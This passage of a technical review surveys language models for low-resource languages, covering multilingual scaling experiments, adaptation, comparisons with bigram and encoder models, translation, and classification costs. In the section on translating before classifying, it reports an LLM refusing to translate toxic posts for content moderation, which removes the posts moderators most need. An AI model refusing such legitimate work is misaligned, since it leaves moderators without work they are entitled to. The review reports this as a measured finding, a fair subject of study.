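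Almost nobody has published error rates by gender, age, accent or dialect for these languages. Muchai and colleagues state that they did not evaluate demographic factors, and Chen and colleagues, Nahabwe and colleagues, and Akera and colleagues give no such breakdown. Diallo and colleagues' Bambara test has only one speaker, a man, so it cannot show how well any model recognizes women's speech. Olufemi and colleagues note that the test has few speakers for several of their languages, which would make comparisons between groups unreliable even if the speakers were labelled by group.

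CLEAR Global trained speech recognition models for African languages on human recordings and synthetic speech, which was available only in male voices. To the team's surprise, the added male speech did not seem to make the models worse at recognizing women's speech. This evidence is weak, because CLEAR Global describes parts of the available test data as very poor. It also does not show whether the models made more errors on women's speech even without the synthetic data.

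The nearest evidence on dialects comes from Luganda and Soga, two closely related, neighbouring Bantu languages in Uganda. The largest Omnilingual model had a WER of 31.9 percent in Luganda and 64.1 percent in Soga. After Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on each language, the WER was 11.2 percent in Luganda and 42.8 percent in Soga. Speakers of a Luganda dialect that is rare in the training recordings might face a similar gap, but these tests don't measure it because they give only one score for Luganda as a whole.

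## Training experiments on sharing one model among many languages

Benchmarks show that a model does worse in Soga than in Luganda, but not the reason. To find causes, researchers train many models that are identical except for one factor, such as the amount of training text in other languages, and compare the results. Training many models takes a lot of compute, so the experiments with the most models use very small ones.

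### Ten thousand small models

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained 1,989 models on one language each and 8,454 on several, covering 252 languages. The same group later built the Goldfish models. For each target language they varied four factors:

- the amount of its own text, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens where that much existed
- the amount of text added from ten other languages, from 10 million to 1 billion tokens in total
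- whether those ten languages were the most or the least similar to it in grammar, location and vocabulary
- the size of the multilingual model, about 9, 20 or 46 million parameters

The target language kept its own tokeniser in every model, so worse tokenisation can't explain a lower score. Chang and colleagues expressed each multilingual model's score as the amount of text a single-language model would need to match it. They estimated this amount by plotting how the single-language models' scores rise with more text.

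| Model size (parameters) | Own text (tokens) | Added text (tokens) | Same effect as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 million | 1 million | 100 million, similar languages | 33% more own text |
| 46 million | 1 million | 100 million, dissimilar languages | 22% more |
| 46 million | 1 million | 1 billion, similar languages | 22% more |
| 9 million | 1 million | 100 million, similar languages | 12% more |
| 46 million | 1 billion | 1 billion, similar languages | 63% less |
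| 9 million | 1 billion | 1 billion, similar languages | 88% less |

The gain is modest even in the best case. Adding 100 million tokens in other languages helped as much as adding a third of a million tokens in the low-resource language, or roughly two or three novels. Chang and colleagues point out that finding more text in the language itself may be more practical.

The gain also disappears as a language's own text grows. When a language had 10 million tokens of its own, adding a billion tokens from other languages hurt all but the largest models. When it had 100 million or more, the added text hurt models of every size. Researchers call this harm the "curse of multilinguality".

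### Limited capacity as the cause

The usual explanation is limited capacity, meaning the model has too few parameters for all its languages. A language with little text needs only some of the parameters, and it benefits from training on other languages that share its patterns. A language with a lot of text needs more parameters, and the other languages compete with it for them. The table supports this explanation, since the larger models gained more and lost less.

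For high-resource languages, training with similar languages did slightly more harm than training with dissimilar ones, even though similar languages should need fewer parameters of their own. Chang and colleagues call this surprising.

These results are also hard to apply to current models, which have much more capacity. A model with 8 billion parameters, small by today's standards, is about 175 times larger than the largest in this experiment. Chang and colleagues accept that larger models are less likely to run out of capacity. But they argue that a model big enough for dozens of high-resource languages would be impractically large, since one estimate is that English alone needs 70 billion parameters.

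### Larger models

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, tested this with 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Adding languages still raised the loss, a measure of prediction error whose exponential is the perplexity. But the penalty shrank as models grew, and extra parameters reduced it more than extra text did. They summarised the pattern in a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of text:

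L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the language being tested. L∞ is the error that no model can avoid. The second term is the error from having too few parameters and the third is the error from having too little text. The fitted values were φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Quadrupling the number of languages therefore increases the second term by 16 percent (4^0.11 ≈ 1.16), because the other languages take up some of the model's capacity, and reduces the third by 5 percent (4^−0.04 ≈ 0.95), because they make up for some of the missing text.

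To quadruple the number of languages without raising the loss in any of them, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32 percent less per language. Training computation is the product of the two, so it would be about 3.8 times the original. Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take four times the original computation, so sharing one model saves only about 4 percent. The bigger practical advantage is having one model to run and maintain instead of four.

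This calculation assumes that every language has the same amount of training text and that no text is repeated during training, neither of which is true of low-resource languages. Most of the experiments also centre on nine languages, including English, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, all of which have far more text than most languages.

Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, tried adding capacity without adding much computation. A mixture-of-experts model stores several blocks of parameters, called experts, and in this design uses one for each token in each layer. They compared models trained on 12 and on 200 languages, with the same number of tokens per language, and measured the loss on the original 12. In an ordinary model, the additional languages raised perplexity by about 8 percent. With 32 experts, perplexity rose by about 1.4 percent, so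 the extra capacity removed 83 percent of the increase in loss. On translated test sentences from outside the training collection, it removed between 20 and 62 percent.

In the largest of these models, covering many languages helped early in training and hurt later. This matches the small models, where it went from helping to hurting as the amount of text grew.

Dag and colleagues expanded a 32-expert model from 50 languages to 200. With 1.92 times as much computation, the average loss in the original 50 languages returned to its earlier level, but 32 of them still did worse than before. A configuration that restored all 50 needed 2.32 times the computation.

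Poor data may be part of the problem too. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies 3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens in 25 to 400 languages. It attributes the harm to limited capacity and uneven data quality, and proposes the name "curse of capacity". *ÜberWeb* (2026) argues that selecting text carefully can remove much of the interference without more computation. This is plausible because corpora for small languages often contain text in the wrong language, so adding languages usually means adding worse text. But Dag and colleagues gave their ordinary and mixture-of-experts models the same text, and the extra experts still removed most of the penalty. Capacity therefore matters, although some of the extra capacity may have been used to absorb bad text.

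### Which languages help each other

Chang and colleagues found that similarity in grammar mattered most, accounting for 24.2 percent of the variation in their low-resource results. Adding geography and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4 percent. They could add only the 48 languages with at least 100 million tokens, so for many small languages even the ten most similar were not close relatives.

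Longpre and colleagues measured how training on one language affects learning of another in models with 2 billion parameters. They trained each model on equal parts of two languages and counted the tokens it needed to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of a single language. A model that needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion in each language, scores zero because the second language neither helped nor hurt. One that needs 63 billion scores +0.5, and one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5.

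Longpre and colleagues measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the others from related training data. In most pairs, the languages interfered with each other. The average effect was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for the rest. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, as did Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages. When two languages came from different families and used different scripts, often only one helped the other.

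Longpre and colleagues found that script had a larger effect than language family, while Chang and colleagues found that shared vocabulary had little effect. Their tokenisers may explain the difference. Longpre and colleagues used one tokeniser for all languages, so languages with the same script share more tokens, whereas Chang and colleagues gave each target language its own tokeniser.

Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative scores with every other language, but that isn't good evidence against combining Pashto with Persian in practice. Pashto has far less than 42 billion tokens of text, so the models must have been trained on the same pages many times.

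### Adapting an existing model

Few groups can afford to train a large model from scratch. It is cheaper to continue pretraining an existing model on new text, as Zamir and colleagues did for Chichewa. Longpre and colleagues compared the two methods and found that starting from a multilingual model was better until training exceeded 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, which is far more than low-resource languages have.

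In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted open-weight models to 20 African languages with about 25 billion tokens. Swahili, one of the languages with the most text, had 2.9 billion tokens, and Tswana had 92 million. They capped each language with a lot of text at about a billion tokens and repeated the text of those with little up to five times. To limit forgetting, they added text in English, French, Portuguese and Arabic. The scores for African languages below are averages over seven tasks, including translation, exams and mathematics.

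| Model | African languages, before | African languages, after | Change in English and French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 | −10.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 | −6.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 | −5.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 | −1.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 | −3.8% |

Gemma 3 12B was the strongest in African languages at the start, but both Qwen models overtook it. Yu and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters more than its previous exposure to the languages. The type of training text also mattered. When Gemma 3 12B was trained only on ordinary text in the 24 languages, its translation score rose from 52.5 to 65.8, but its mathematics score fell from 24.1 to 23.8. Adding code, mathematics and machine-translated English documents raised the mathematics score to 30.9.

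Adapting a model to some African languages helped very little with others, even related ones. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 4B, a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, on Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, which were not among the 20. It scored 32.3 before adaptation and 32.0 afterwards, even though Lingala and Luganda are Bantu languages like Swahili and Zulu. When the team added these five and 25 other languages to the training text, the score rose to 48.6, and the average for the original 20 didn't change.

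Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025), in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, tested capacity directly by enlarging models before adapting them. They copied the weights of an English model with 180 million parameters into a model with 572 million that initially gave the same outputs, then adapted both to 12 languages, separately and together. The enlarged models generally did better on the same text, especially on longer passages, but the gain was less consistent for the smallest languages.

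In most languages, adapting a model to that language alone gave better grammar scores than adapting it to all 12 together. Northern Sámi, with only 75 million tokens, was the clearest exception. Its relatives Finnish and Estonian were in the mixture and may have helped, but the experiment did not test that. The adapted models also outperformed Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 4B in eight of 13 languages on tests of grammar and text prediction, which don't measure whether a small model can answer questions or follow instructions.

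### What adapted models lose

The English and French losses in the table are examples of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model had learned. A model can also lose abilities in the languages it is being trained on. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) continued the pretraining of Gemma 3 4B on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages from five families. They also trained a specialist model for each family on 5 billion tokens.

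| Measure, in the languages trained on | Original | One model for all 32 | Five family specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 10.2 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Translation, chrF | 33.3 | 53.7 | 44.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 69.9% | 60.2% | 69.6% |

The joint model predicted text much better and understood it worse. This matters for the scaling laws too, because they predict only loss.

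The specialists avoided the drop in comprehension but translated less well than the joint model. Much of that shortfall comes from the Austronesian specialist, which returned nothing for 57.5 percent of translation prompts. Without that family, the gap in chrF between the joint model and the specialists shrinks from 9.6 points to 4.4. The two kinds of model also had different training schedules, which could account for some of the remaining gap.

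Ahuja and Blevins then restored six of the joint model's middle layers to their original values. Comprehension recovered by 5.9 points, but translation fell by 3.5. Keeping those layers fixed while training the specialists raised their comprehension to 71.1 percent, slightly above the original model. No single set of layers was best for both tasks.

Speech models have a similar trade-off. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) compares training different parts of a speech recogniser. Training only the decoder kept the English word error rate at 18.3 percent but left a character error rate of 34.7 percent in Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu. Training only the encoder lowered the Lelepa rate to 29.9 percent but raised the English rate to 31.3 percent.

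### Adding languages in fine-tuning

Chen and Jumelet's grammar tests suggested that post-training weakens a model's grasp of small languages. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, tested a possible remedy, adding more languages to the fine-tuning data. In 220 runs, they fine-tuned five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on either mathematics problems or instructions for calling software tools. The data covered up to ten languages, with the same examples translated into each.

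Adding one language to English also improved English results in 75 percent of comparisons. Scores in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu tended to keep rising as the number of languages grew. Only the smallest model got worse with more languages, and only on tool calls. But each new language added a full set of examples, so a model trained on ten languages got ten times as many as one trained on English alone. Some of the gain may come from the extra examples. Dhaliwal and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a fixed number of tokens.

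### The largest commercial models

None of these experiments used a model on the scale of the leading commercial ones. Yu and colleagues adapted models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Dag and colleagues tested one with 21 billion, of which it uses only 1.15 billion for each token. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training text. Of the company reports that Longpre and colleagues reviewed, only the one for Meta's Llama 3 covered multilingual scaling, and only briefly. Only 8 percent of Llama 3's training tokens were not English. Ahuja and Blevins could not check whether the 22 languages they treated as new to Gemma 3 were in its original training text, even though the model's weights are public.

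Longpre and colleagues' published figures imply that α in their scaling law is about 0.45, so a model with 100 times as many parameters would have roughly an eighth of the error that comes from limited capacity (100^0.45 ≈ 8). That error includes the penalty for adding languages, so the curse of multilinguality should be small in very large models if the law still holds far beyond 8 billion parameters.

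The error from too little text does not shrink this way, because the third term in the law doesn't depend on the number of parameters. For a language with a few million tokens, a bigger model would help much less than more text. This would fit the benchmark results, in which the largest models nearly close the gap in Yoruba but fail in Ekpeye. However, commercial developers may also translate text, buy data or fine-tune in more languages, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributes. To find out, a developer would have to train the same large model with and without its smallest languages and publish both sets of scores.

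## Direct comparisons with simpler models

In languages where LLMs had very little training text, a model that only counts pairs of tokens has sometimes predicted text better than LLMs from 2022 to 2024 with billions of parameters. Newer LLMs handle grammar far better than such a model. A small model trained to classify or translate text in a low-resource language often matches or beats an LLM at that task and costs far less to run, but someone has to produce the training examples.

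### Bigram models against multilingual LLMs

Chang and colleagues ran the broadest test. They trained 1,154 Goldfish models, each on a single language, covering 350 languages. The largest have 125 million parameters, and none was trained on more than a gigabyte of text. For each language, they also built a bigram model from the same text with the same tokeniser. They measured perplexity on FLORES-200, a set of professionally translated sentences kept out of the training text, and compared the results with those of four multilingual LLMs.

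| LLM | Languages compared | Bigram model better | Goldfish better |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B | 46 | 20 (43%) | 32 (70%) |
| XGLM 4.5B | 102 | 24 (24%) | 60 (59%) |
| MaLA-500 10B | 175 | 11 (6%) | 111 (63%) |
| XGLM 7.5B | 30 | 0 | 2 (7%) |

Goldfish beat the bigram models in all 202 languages where both were available. XGLM 7.5B did much better than the other LLMs because it covers only 30 languages, most of which have plenty of text.

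The LLMs did worst where text was scarce. In the 73 languages with a gigabyte of Goldfish training text, XGLM 4.5B had an average perplexity of 78.6, close to Goldfish's 76.9 and far better than the bigram models' 112.3. In the 22 languages with at least 100 megabytes but less than a gigabyte, XGLM averaged 143.9, worse than the bigram models (132.6) and much worse than Goldfish (102.7).

The bigram models often had much more text in the language than the LLMs did, so these comparisons don't show that counting is a better method than a neural network. Every Goldfish language has at least 5 megabytes, about 70 times as much as the 0.07 megabytes of Akan in BLOOM's training text. The back-off rule also gives the bigram models a slight advantage. The results do show that a language's appearance on an LLM's list of supported languages can be very weak evidence that the model handles it well.

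Chang and colleagues also tested grammar in 74 languages with *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), the set of sentence pairs that test agreement. They compared Goldfish with six multilingual models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

| Model | Grammar (guessing 50%) | Reading, Belebele (guessing 25%) | Everyday reasoning, XCOPA (guessing 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | 78.8% | 28.2% | 55.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 78.0% | 22.7% | 59.7% |
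| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.4% | 28.9% | 55.9% |
| XGLM 1.7B | 62.7% | 28.2% | 57.6% |

Goldfish had the highest average grammar score, but only by 0.8 points, and was the best model in 25 of the 74 languages. None of the models did much better than guessing on reading or reasoning. A Goldfish model can therefore help check spelling or choose between transcripts, but it can't answer questions.

Samples from the Goldfish models show that even grammatical writing requires a lot of training text. Asked to continue "Goldfish are", the English model trained on 5 megabytes repeats "of the most". The version trained on 100 megabytes writes "a great way to get your fish in the wild", which is grammatical but makes no sense. Only 166 of the 350 languages Goldfish covers had 100 megabytes of text.

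### Newer LLMs on a harder grammar test

*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) compared word counts, Goldfish and more recent LLMs on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative. The test has 12,866 pairs of sentences in 33 languages, such as the standard English "She does not drink milk anymore" and the nonstandard "She drinks milk anymore", and is scored in the same way as MultiBLiMP.

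| Model | Average | Icelandic | Slovak | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 63.2% | 53.2% | 50.0% | 62.3% |
| Goldfish, 100 megabytes of text | 86.5% | 76.6% | 77.2% | 86.3% |
| Goldfish, 1 gigabyte of text | 94.8% | 91.5% | 96.3% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.4% | 66.0% | 76.5% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.6% | 85.1% | 84.4% | 99.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.9% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 99.1% |

The 5-gram model did only a little better than guessing because it looks back four words, and the negative is often further away. All twelve multilingual LLMs beat it easily on average, but only three of them beat the one-gigabyte Goldfish, which has 125 million parameters, compared with 70 billion for Llama 3.1 70B.

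The pattern is reversed in English, where every LLM scores above 98 percent and Goldfish scores 92.9 percent. Icelandic has only 47 pairs, so its scores have margins of error of about 8 points or more. Most of the 33 languages are European, and nearly all have a gigabyte of text, so the test doesn't cover the languages with the least data.

*Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) also favours models with a narrower focus. It compares separate models for Telugu, Tamil, Kannada and Malayalam with one model for all four, using bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text from a model's predictions. Lower is better, and the separate models scored better in every language. The joint model's figure was 7 percent higher in Tamil and 15 percent higher in Malayalam. Ordinary perplexity, which is measured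 per token, favoured the joint model in Telugu and Tamil, but only because its tokeniser splits text into more pieces that are each easier to predict.

*NE-BERT* (2026) introduces an encoder built for nine languages of Northeast India. Its average perplexity was 2.21, against 2.77 for mBERT and 16.88 and 35.29 for two encoders built for India's larger languages. These models use different tokenisers too, but NE-BERT's produces the fewest tokens per word, which makes each token harder to predict. Its advantage is therefore probably larger than the difference in perplexity suggests.

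### Word counts against pretrained encoders

The most common language task is sorting text into categories, and the method that takes the least compute is a linear classifier over counts of words and characters. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares such a classifier with Laya, a pretrained encoder, after training both on the same LLM-labelled examples. Laya was 21.1 points more accurate with 5 percent of the examples, but its lead shrank to 0.9 points with all of them, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

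Pretraining thus mostly makes up for a lack of labeled data. An encoder pretrained on little text in the language would probably start with a smaller lead over simpler models.

*Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) includes a compromise between the two methods. A pretrained multilingual encoder turns each text into a vector, and logistic regression classifies the vectors. Only the logistic regression is trained, so training is almost as quick as with word counts, but the encoder still has to process every text.

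In 2023, Jiang, Yang and colleagues proposed an even simpler method in *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*. It uses gzip, an ordinary file-compression program that saves space by storing repeated strings only once. Two articles about football share many words, so compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. To label a new article, the method finds the two training articles that compress best with it and uses their labels. It needs no pretraining, and it seemed to beat fine-tuned encoders on news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili.

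Ken Schutte reran the code and found a scoring error that had inflated the results. When the two nearest articles had different labels, the code counted the answer as correct if either label was right, but the encoders had only one guess per article. Suppose both neighbours have the right label for 70 of 100 articles, exactly one does for 20, and neither does for 10. The code would report 90 percent accuracy, while picking one of the two labels at random would give about 80 percent. The method is also slow because it compares each new text with every training text. With 10,000 training articles, classifying a million messages would take ten billion compressions.

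Character counts work best when spelling reveals the answer, as in identifying a text's language. GlotLID, for example, beat GPT-5 by a wide margin in Ortiz Suarez and colleagues' tests on African languages. Labels for this task are also easy to find, because any text known to be in Hausa is a labelled example of Hausa.

### Fine-tuned encoders against prompted LLMs

AfroBench offers the widest comparison for African languages. For each task with training data, Ojo and colleagues fine-tuned AfroXLMR and compared it with twelve LLMs from 2024 or earlier, using each LLM's best-performing prompt.

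| Task | Fine-tuned AfroXLMR | Best prompted LLM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people and places | 84.6 | 50.8 | +33.8 |
| Tagging parts of speech | 89.4 | 62.8 | +26.6 |
| Sorting requests into 40 types | 93.7 | 74.3 | +19.4 |
| Detecting hate speech | 77.2 | 63.5 | +13.7 |
| Judging sentiment | 72.1 | 68.3 | +3.8 |
| Sorting text by topic | 74.4 | 76.7 | −2.3 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 61.4 | 64.3 | −2.9 |

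The encoder's biggest leads came on tasks with many categories or strict labelling rules. A model can usually recognise a text about sport from its general training, but it needs examples to learn how a particular dataset divides up 40 kinds of request. The hate speech data, for instance, separates tweets that are merely abusive from those that attack a group. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled a Yoruba tweet that called Igbo people brainless as abusive, but correctly changed the label to hate when given five examples.

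Adding examples to the prompt did not always help. Five examples raised GPT-4o's average hate speech score from 63.5 to 69.3, still well below the encoder's. But Gemini 1.5 Pro's part-of-speech tagging score fell from 60.8 to 33.2.

Newer LLMs are better at this kind of task. *AfriSUD* (2026) tests part-of-speech tagging in nine African languages. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 72.3 percent, GPT-5.2 76.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.2. With five examples, Gemini reached 86.7. These scores aren't directly comparable with AfroXLMR's 89.4 on AfroBench, which uses different texts, but the gap on tagging is probably much smaller than it was in 2024.

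A few labelled examples can give more than 90 percent of the score from training on the full set of labels, according to Moore and colleagues' summary of the results of MasakhaNEWS, a 2023 collection of news articles in African languages.

These tests mostly cover the better-resourced African languages. *Ibom NLP* (Kalejaiye, Beyene and colleagues, 2025) covers Anaang, Efik, Ibibio and Oro, four smaller languages from southern Nigeria. Linguists who speak these languages translated about 3,000 English sentences into each, and about a thousand of those had topic labels. The team fine-tuned encoders on 701 labelled sentences per language and tested them, along with several LLMs, on 204.

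| Model | Labelled examples | Anaang | Efik | Ibibio | Oro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, a general multilingual encoder | 701 | 65.0% | 57.5% | 54.9% | 46.1% | 55.9% |
| AfroXLMR-61L, an African encoder | 701 | 69.6% | 71.3% | 66.6% | 66.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 60.8% | 44.1% | 42.1% | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 70.1% | 76.5% | 74.0% | 51.0% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 73.5% | 79.4% | 80.9% | 65.2% | 74.8% |

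Kalejaiye and colleagues' averages for the encoders leave out Anaang, so the averages in the table are recalculated over all four languages. AfroXLMR-61L was pretrained on only one of the four, Efik, yet did nearly as well in the other three. Gemini matched it with no examples and beat it by 6 points with 20 examples. In Oro, which has the fewest speakers, the encoder was still slightly ahead. With 204 test sentences, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the differences within a single language are often too small to trust.

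The choice of LLM mattered more than the choice between an LLM and an encoder. Without examples, GPT-4.1 scored nearly 20 points lower than Gemini, and giving it five examples didn't help.

For languages with more text online, prompting without any examples can be good enough. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that LLMs scored 2 to 7 points lower in South Slavic languages than in English on sentiment, and 3 to 10 points lower on sorting parliamentary debate into 22 topics. Llama 3.3's scores did not drop much either, although Meta lists none of these languages among the eight the model supports.

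### Translating before classifying

If a language has no labelled examples, a classifier trained on English can be used on text translated into English. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Translate, then Detect* on toxic posts and comments in 17 languages. They scored the systems by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic post a higher score than a harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect sorting.

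When no classifier trained on similar data in the language was available, the best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages. That comparison is biased towards translation, because Bell and colleagues could pick the best of many combinations of translator and classifier after seeing the results. But when they used one fixed multilingual classifier for both methods, translation still did better in 12 of the 16.

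Labelled data in the language itself usually worked better than translation. Seven languages had a classifier trained on data from the same source, and translation beat it in only three. Translation also helped more in languages with more text online and better translation systems, so it helps least in languages where labelled data is hardest to find.

Bell and colleagues also asked an LLM directly whether each post was toxic, both in the original language and after translation. In six of the seven lowest-resource languages, translating and then using an ordinary English classifier was more accurate than asking the LLM. But the LLM was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and current commercial models may do much better. The study also uses "lower-resource" broadly, since the seven studied languages with the least text in FineWeb2 include Hindi, which has more than 20 million documents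 there.

An LLM asked to translate toxic posts can refuse, which removes the posts that a moderator most needs to see. Fine-tuning Llama on ordinary translation data lowered the refusal rate in every language. The fine-tuned model translated every post in a sample that an automatic detector had marked as refused. Fine-tuning also improved classification in 11 of the 17 languages, mainly those with more resources, but sometimes made it worse in low-resource languages.

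### Dedicated translation models against LLMs

The most common dedicated translator for low-resource languages is NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), which Meta released in 2022. It covers more than 200 languages and comes in sizes from 600 million to 54 billion parameters. It clearly outperformed early LLMs. In a 2023 comparison that Moore and colleagues cite, ChatGPT beat NLLB in 47 percent of high-resource languages but only 6 percent of low-resource ones.

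The 2024 LLMs came closer to matching dedicated translation models. In AfroBench, the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB averaged a chrF of 40.4 when translating from English or French into African languages, and 47.8 in the other direction. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best LLM tested, scored 37.6 and 41.7.

*From LLM to NMT* (2024) compares Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with the largest NLLB model in 36 languages. Claude may have been trained on much of the widely used FLORES test set, and its scores there were about 1 to 2 points too high. The paper therefore also tests on BBC News sentences published after Claude's training cut-off. On those, Claude beat NLLB in 56 percent of languages when translating into English but only 33 percent when translating from English.

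For the smallest languages, a dedicated model needs training data from a related language. Kalejaiye and colleagues fine-tuned M2M-100, an older Meta translation model with 418 million parameters, on only 1,000 sentence pairs per language, and its average chrF was 19.5. Training it first on 331,000 English–Efik sentence pairs from religious texts, with Efik as the related language, raised the average to 28.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same, 29.6, with ten examples in the prompt.

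Speakers judged the two systems very differently. Three bilingual speakers per language rated translations of 50 sentences into English:

| Language | M2M-100, human rating | Gemini 2.5 Flash, human rating | M2M-100, chrF | Gemini 2.5 Flash, chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efik | 71.3 | 51.1 | 32.0 | 35.3 |
| Anaang | 31.0 | 9.4 | 37.6 | 26.7 |
| Ibibio | 9.8 | 16.8 | 27.7 | 28.7 |

In Efik, Gemini had the higher chrF score, but speakers rated M2M-100 20 points higher. M2M-100 also had a higher chrF score in Anaang than in Efik, but speakers rated its Efik translations more than twice as highly. The sample is small, and Kalejaiye and colleagues dropped Oro because its raters disagreed too much. Still, automatic scores are a poor basis for choosing a translation model for such languages.

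Recent LLMs differ widely in how well they handle low-resource languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests LLMs by having them translate text through other languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 in the best-resourced group and 75.4 in a low-resource group of African and South American languages. The next best model in the low-resource group, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, scored 43.7. A dedicated model with training data can still compete with the newest LLMs, as one did in Abdulmumin and colleagues' test on African science summaries.

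### Using an LLM to train a small model

An LLM can also produce the training data that a small model lacks, a process called distillation. *From LLM to NMT* gives a worked case for translation from Yoruba into English:

1. The largest NLLB model translated about 53,000 Yoruba sentences into English.
2. A 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB model trained on those translations and on an existing set of human translations.
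3. Claude 3 Opus translated 431 BBC Yoruba articles, or 7,996 sentences, for $46.06, a little over half a cent per sentence.
4. The small model continued training on a mixture of Claude's translations and the earlier data.

| System | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 42.0 | 21.1 |
| Largest NLLB, 54 billion parameters | 43.3 | 22.5 |
| Small model before Claude's data | 43.2 | 22.8 |
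| Small model after Claude's data | 44.2 | 22.6 |
| Claude, translating whole articles | 47.1 | 26.2 |

The small model matched NLLB's largest version, which has about 40 times as many parameters. But most of that success came from the NLLB translations in the first step. Claude's data raised chrF by 0.9 points and lowered BLEU by 0.2, so it's unclear whether it helped. Claude itself translated much better when given whole articles than single sentences, but the small model can't use that context because it translates one sentence at a time.

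The same pairs could also train a translator from English into Yoruba. The Yoruba side is real text by journalists, so the small model would learn to write natural Yoruba even if some of the English is awkward. This avoids relying on the LLM to translate into the low-resource language, which it usually does less well than translating out of it.

An LLM can also label a few thousand messages to train a small encoder or linear classifier. The small model learns the LLM's mistakes too, so this makes sense only where the LLM performs well in the language. GPT-4.1 assigned the right topic to only 42 percent of Ibibio sentences, and a classifier trained on its labels would probably do little better.

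### What a million messages cost

Suppose a health service wants to sort a million text messages of about 25 words each into ten categories. A message that length would be around 30 tokens in English, but this example assumes 90 in the service's language, where the tokeniser is less efficient. The instruction adds 110 tokens to each message and the answer takes 5. Prices vary by provider and change often, so the example assumes a small commercial LLM that costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and a large one that costs five times as much.

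For the small LLM, the cost is:

1,000,000 × (200 × $1 + 5 × $5) / 1,000,000 = $225

| Method | Assumption | Cost of a million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on a laptop | 10,000 messages a second | Almost nothing |
| Encoder on a rented graphics processor | 500 messages a second, $2 an hour | $1.11 |
| Small LLM | No examples in the prompt | $225 |
| Large LLM | No examples in the prompt | $1,125 |
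| Small LLM that reasons first | 300 extra output tokens per message | $1,725 |
| Small LLM with 20 examples | 2,000 extra input tokens per message | $2,225 |

The small LLM would cost $165 in English, so less efficient tokenisation adds $60. Examples in the prompt are expensive because the model processes them again for every message, although many providers discount repeated text.

The encoder needs labelled messages for training. If two speakers each label 700 messages, at 30 seconds per message and $20 an hour, the labels cost about $233. Using the small LLM for the whole job costs roughly the same, so the encoder starts to save money after about a million messages. Compared with a large LLM, it starts to save money after about 200,000. If the LLM is reliable enough in the language to supply the labels, labelling 10,000 messages costs $2.25 with the small one and $11.25 with the large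 one.

Researchers face the same costs. Ojo and colleagues spent about $2,500 on each of the two commercial models in AfroBench, which limited how many models they could test.

### Speed, privacy and inspection

Factors other than cost often decide which model to use. A clinic without reliable internet can't use a commercial LLM, and one that handles patients' messages may not be allowed to send them to another company.

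| | Linear classifier | Fine-tuned encoder | Open-weight LLM | Commercial LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Often thousands | Hundreds | None to a few dozen | None to a few dozen |
| Hardware | Any laptop or phone | Ordinary laptop | Powerful graphics processor for the larger models | Internet connection |
| Works offline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside company receives the messages | No | No | No | Yes |
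| Can translate or write replies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspection | Anyone can read the word weights | Testing only | Testing only | Testing only |

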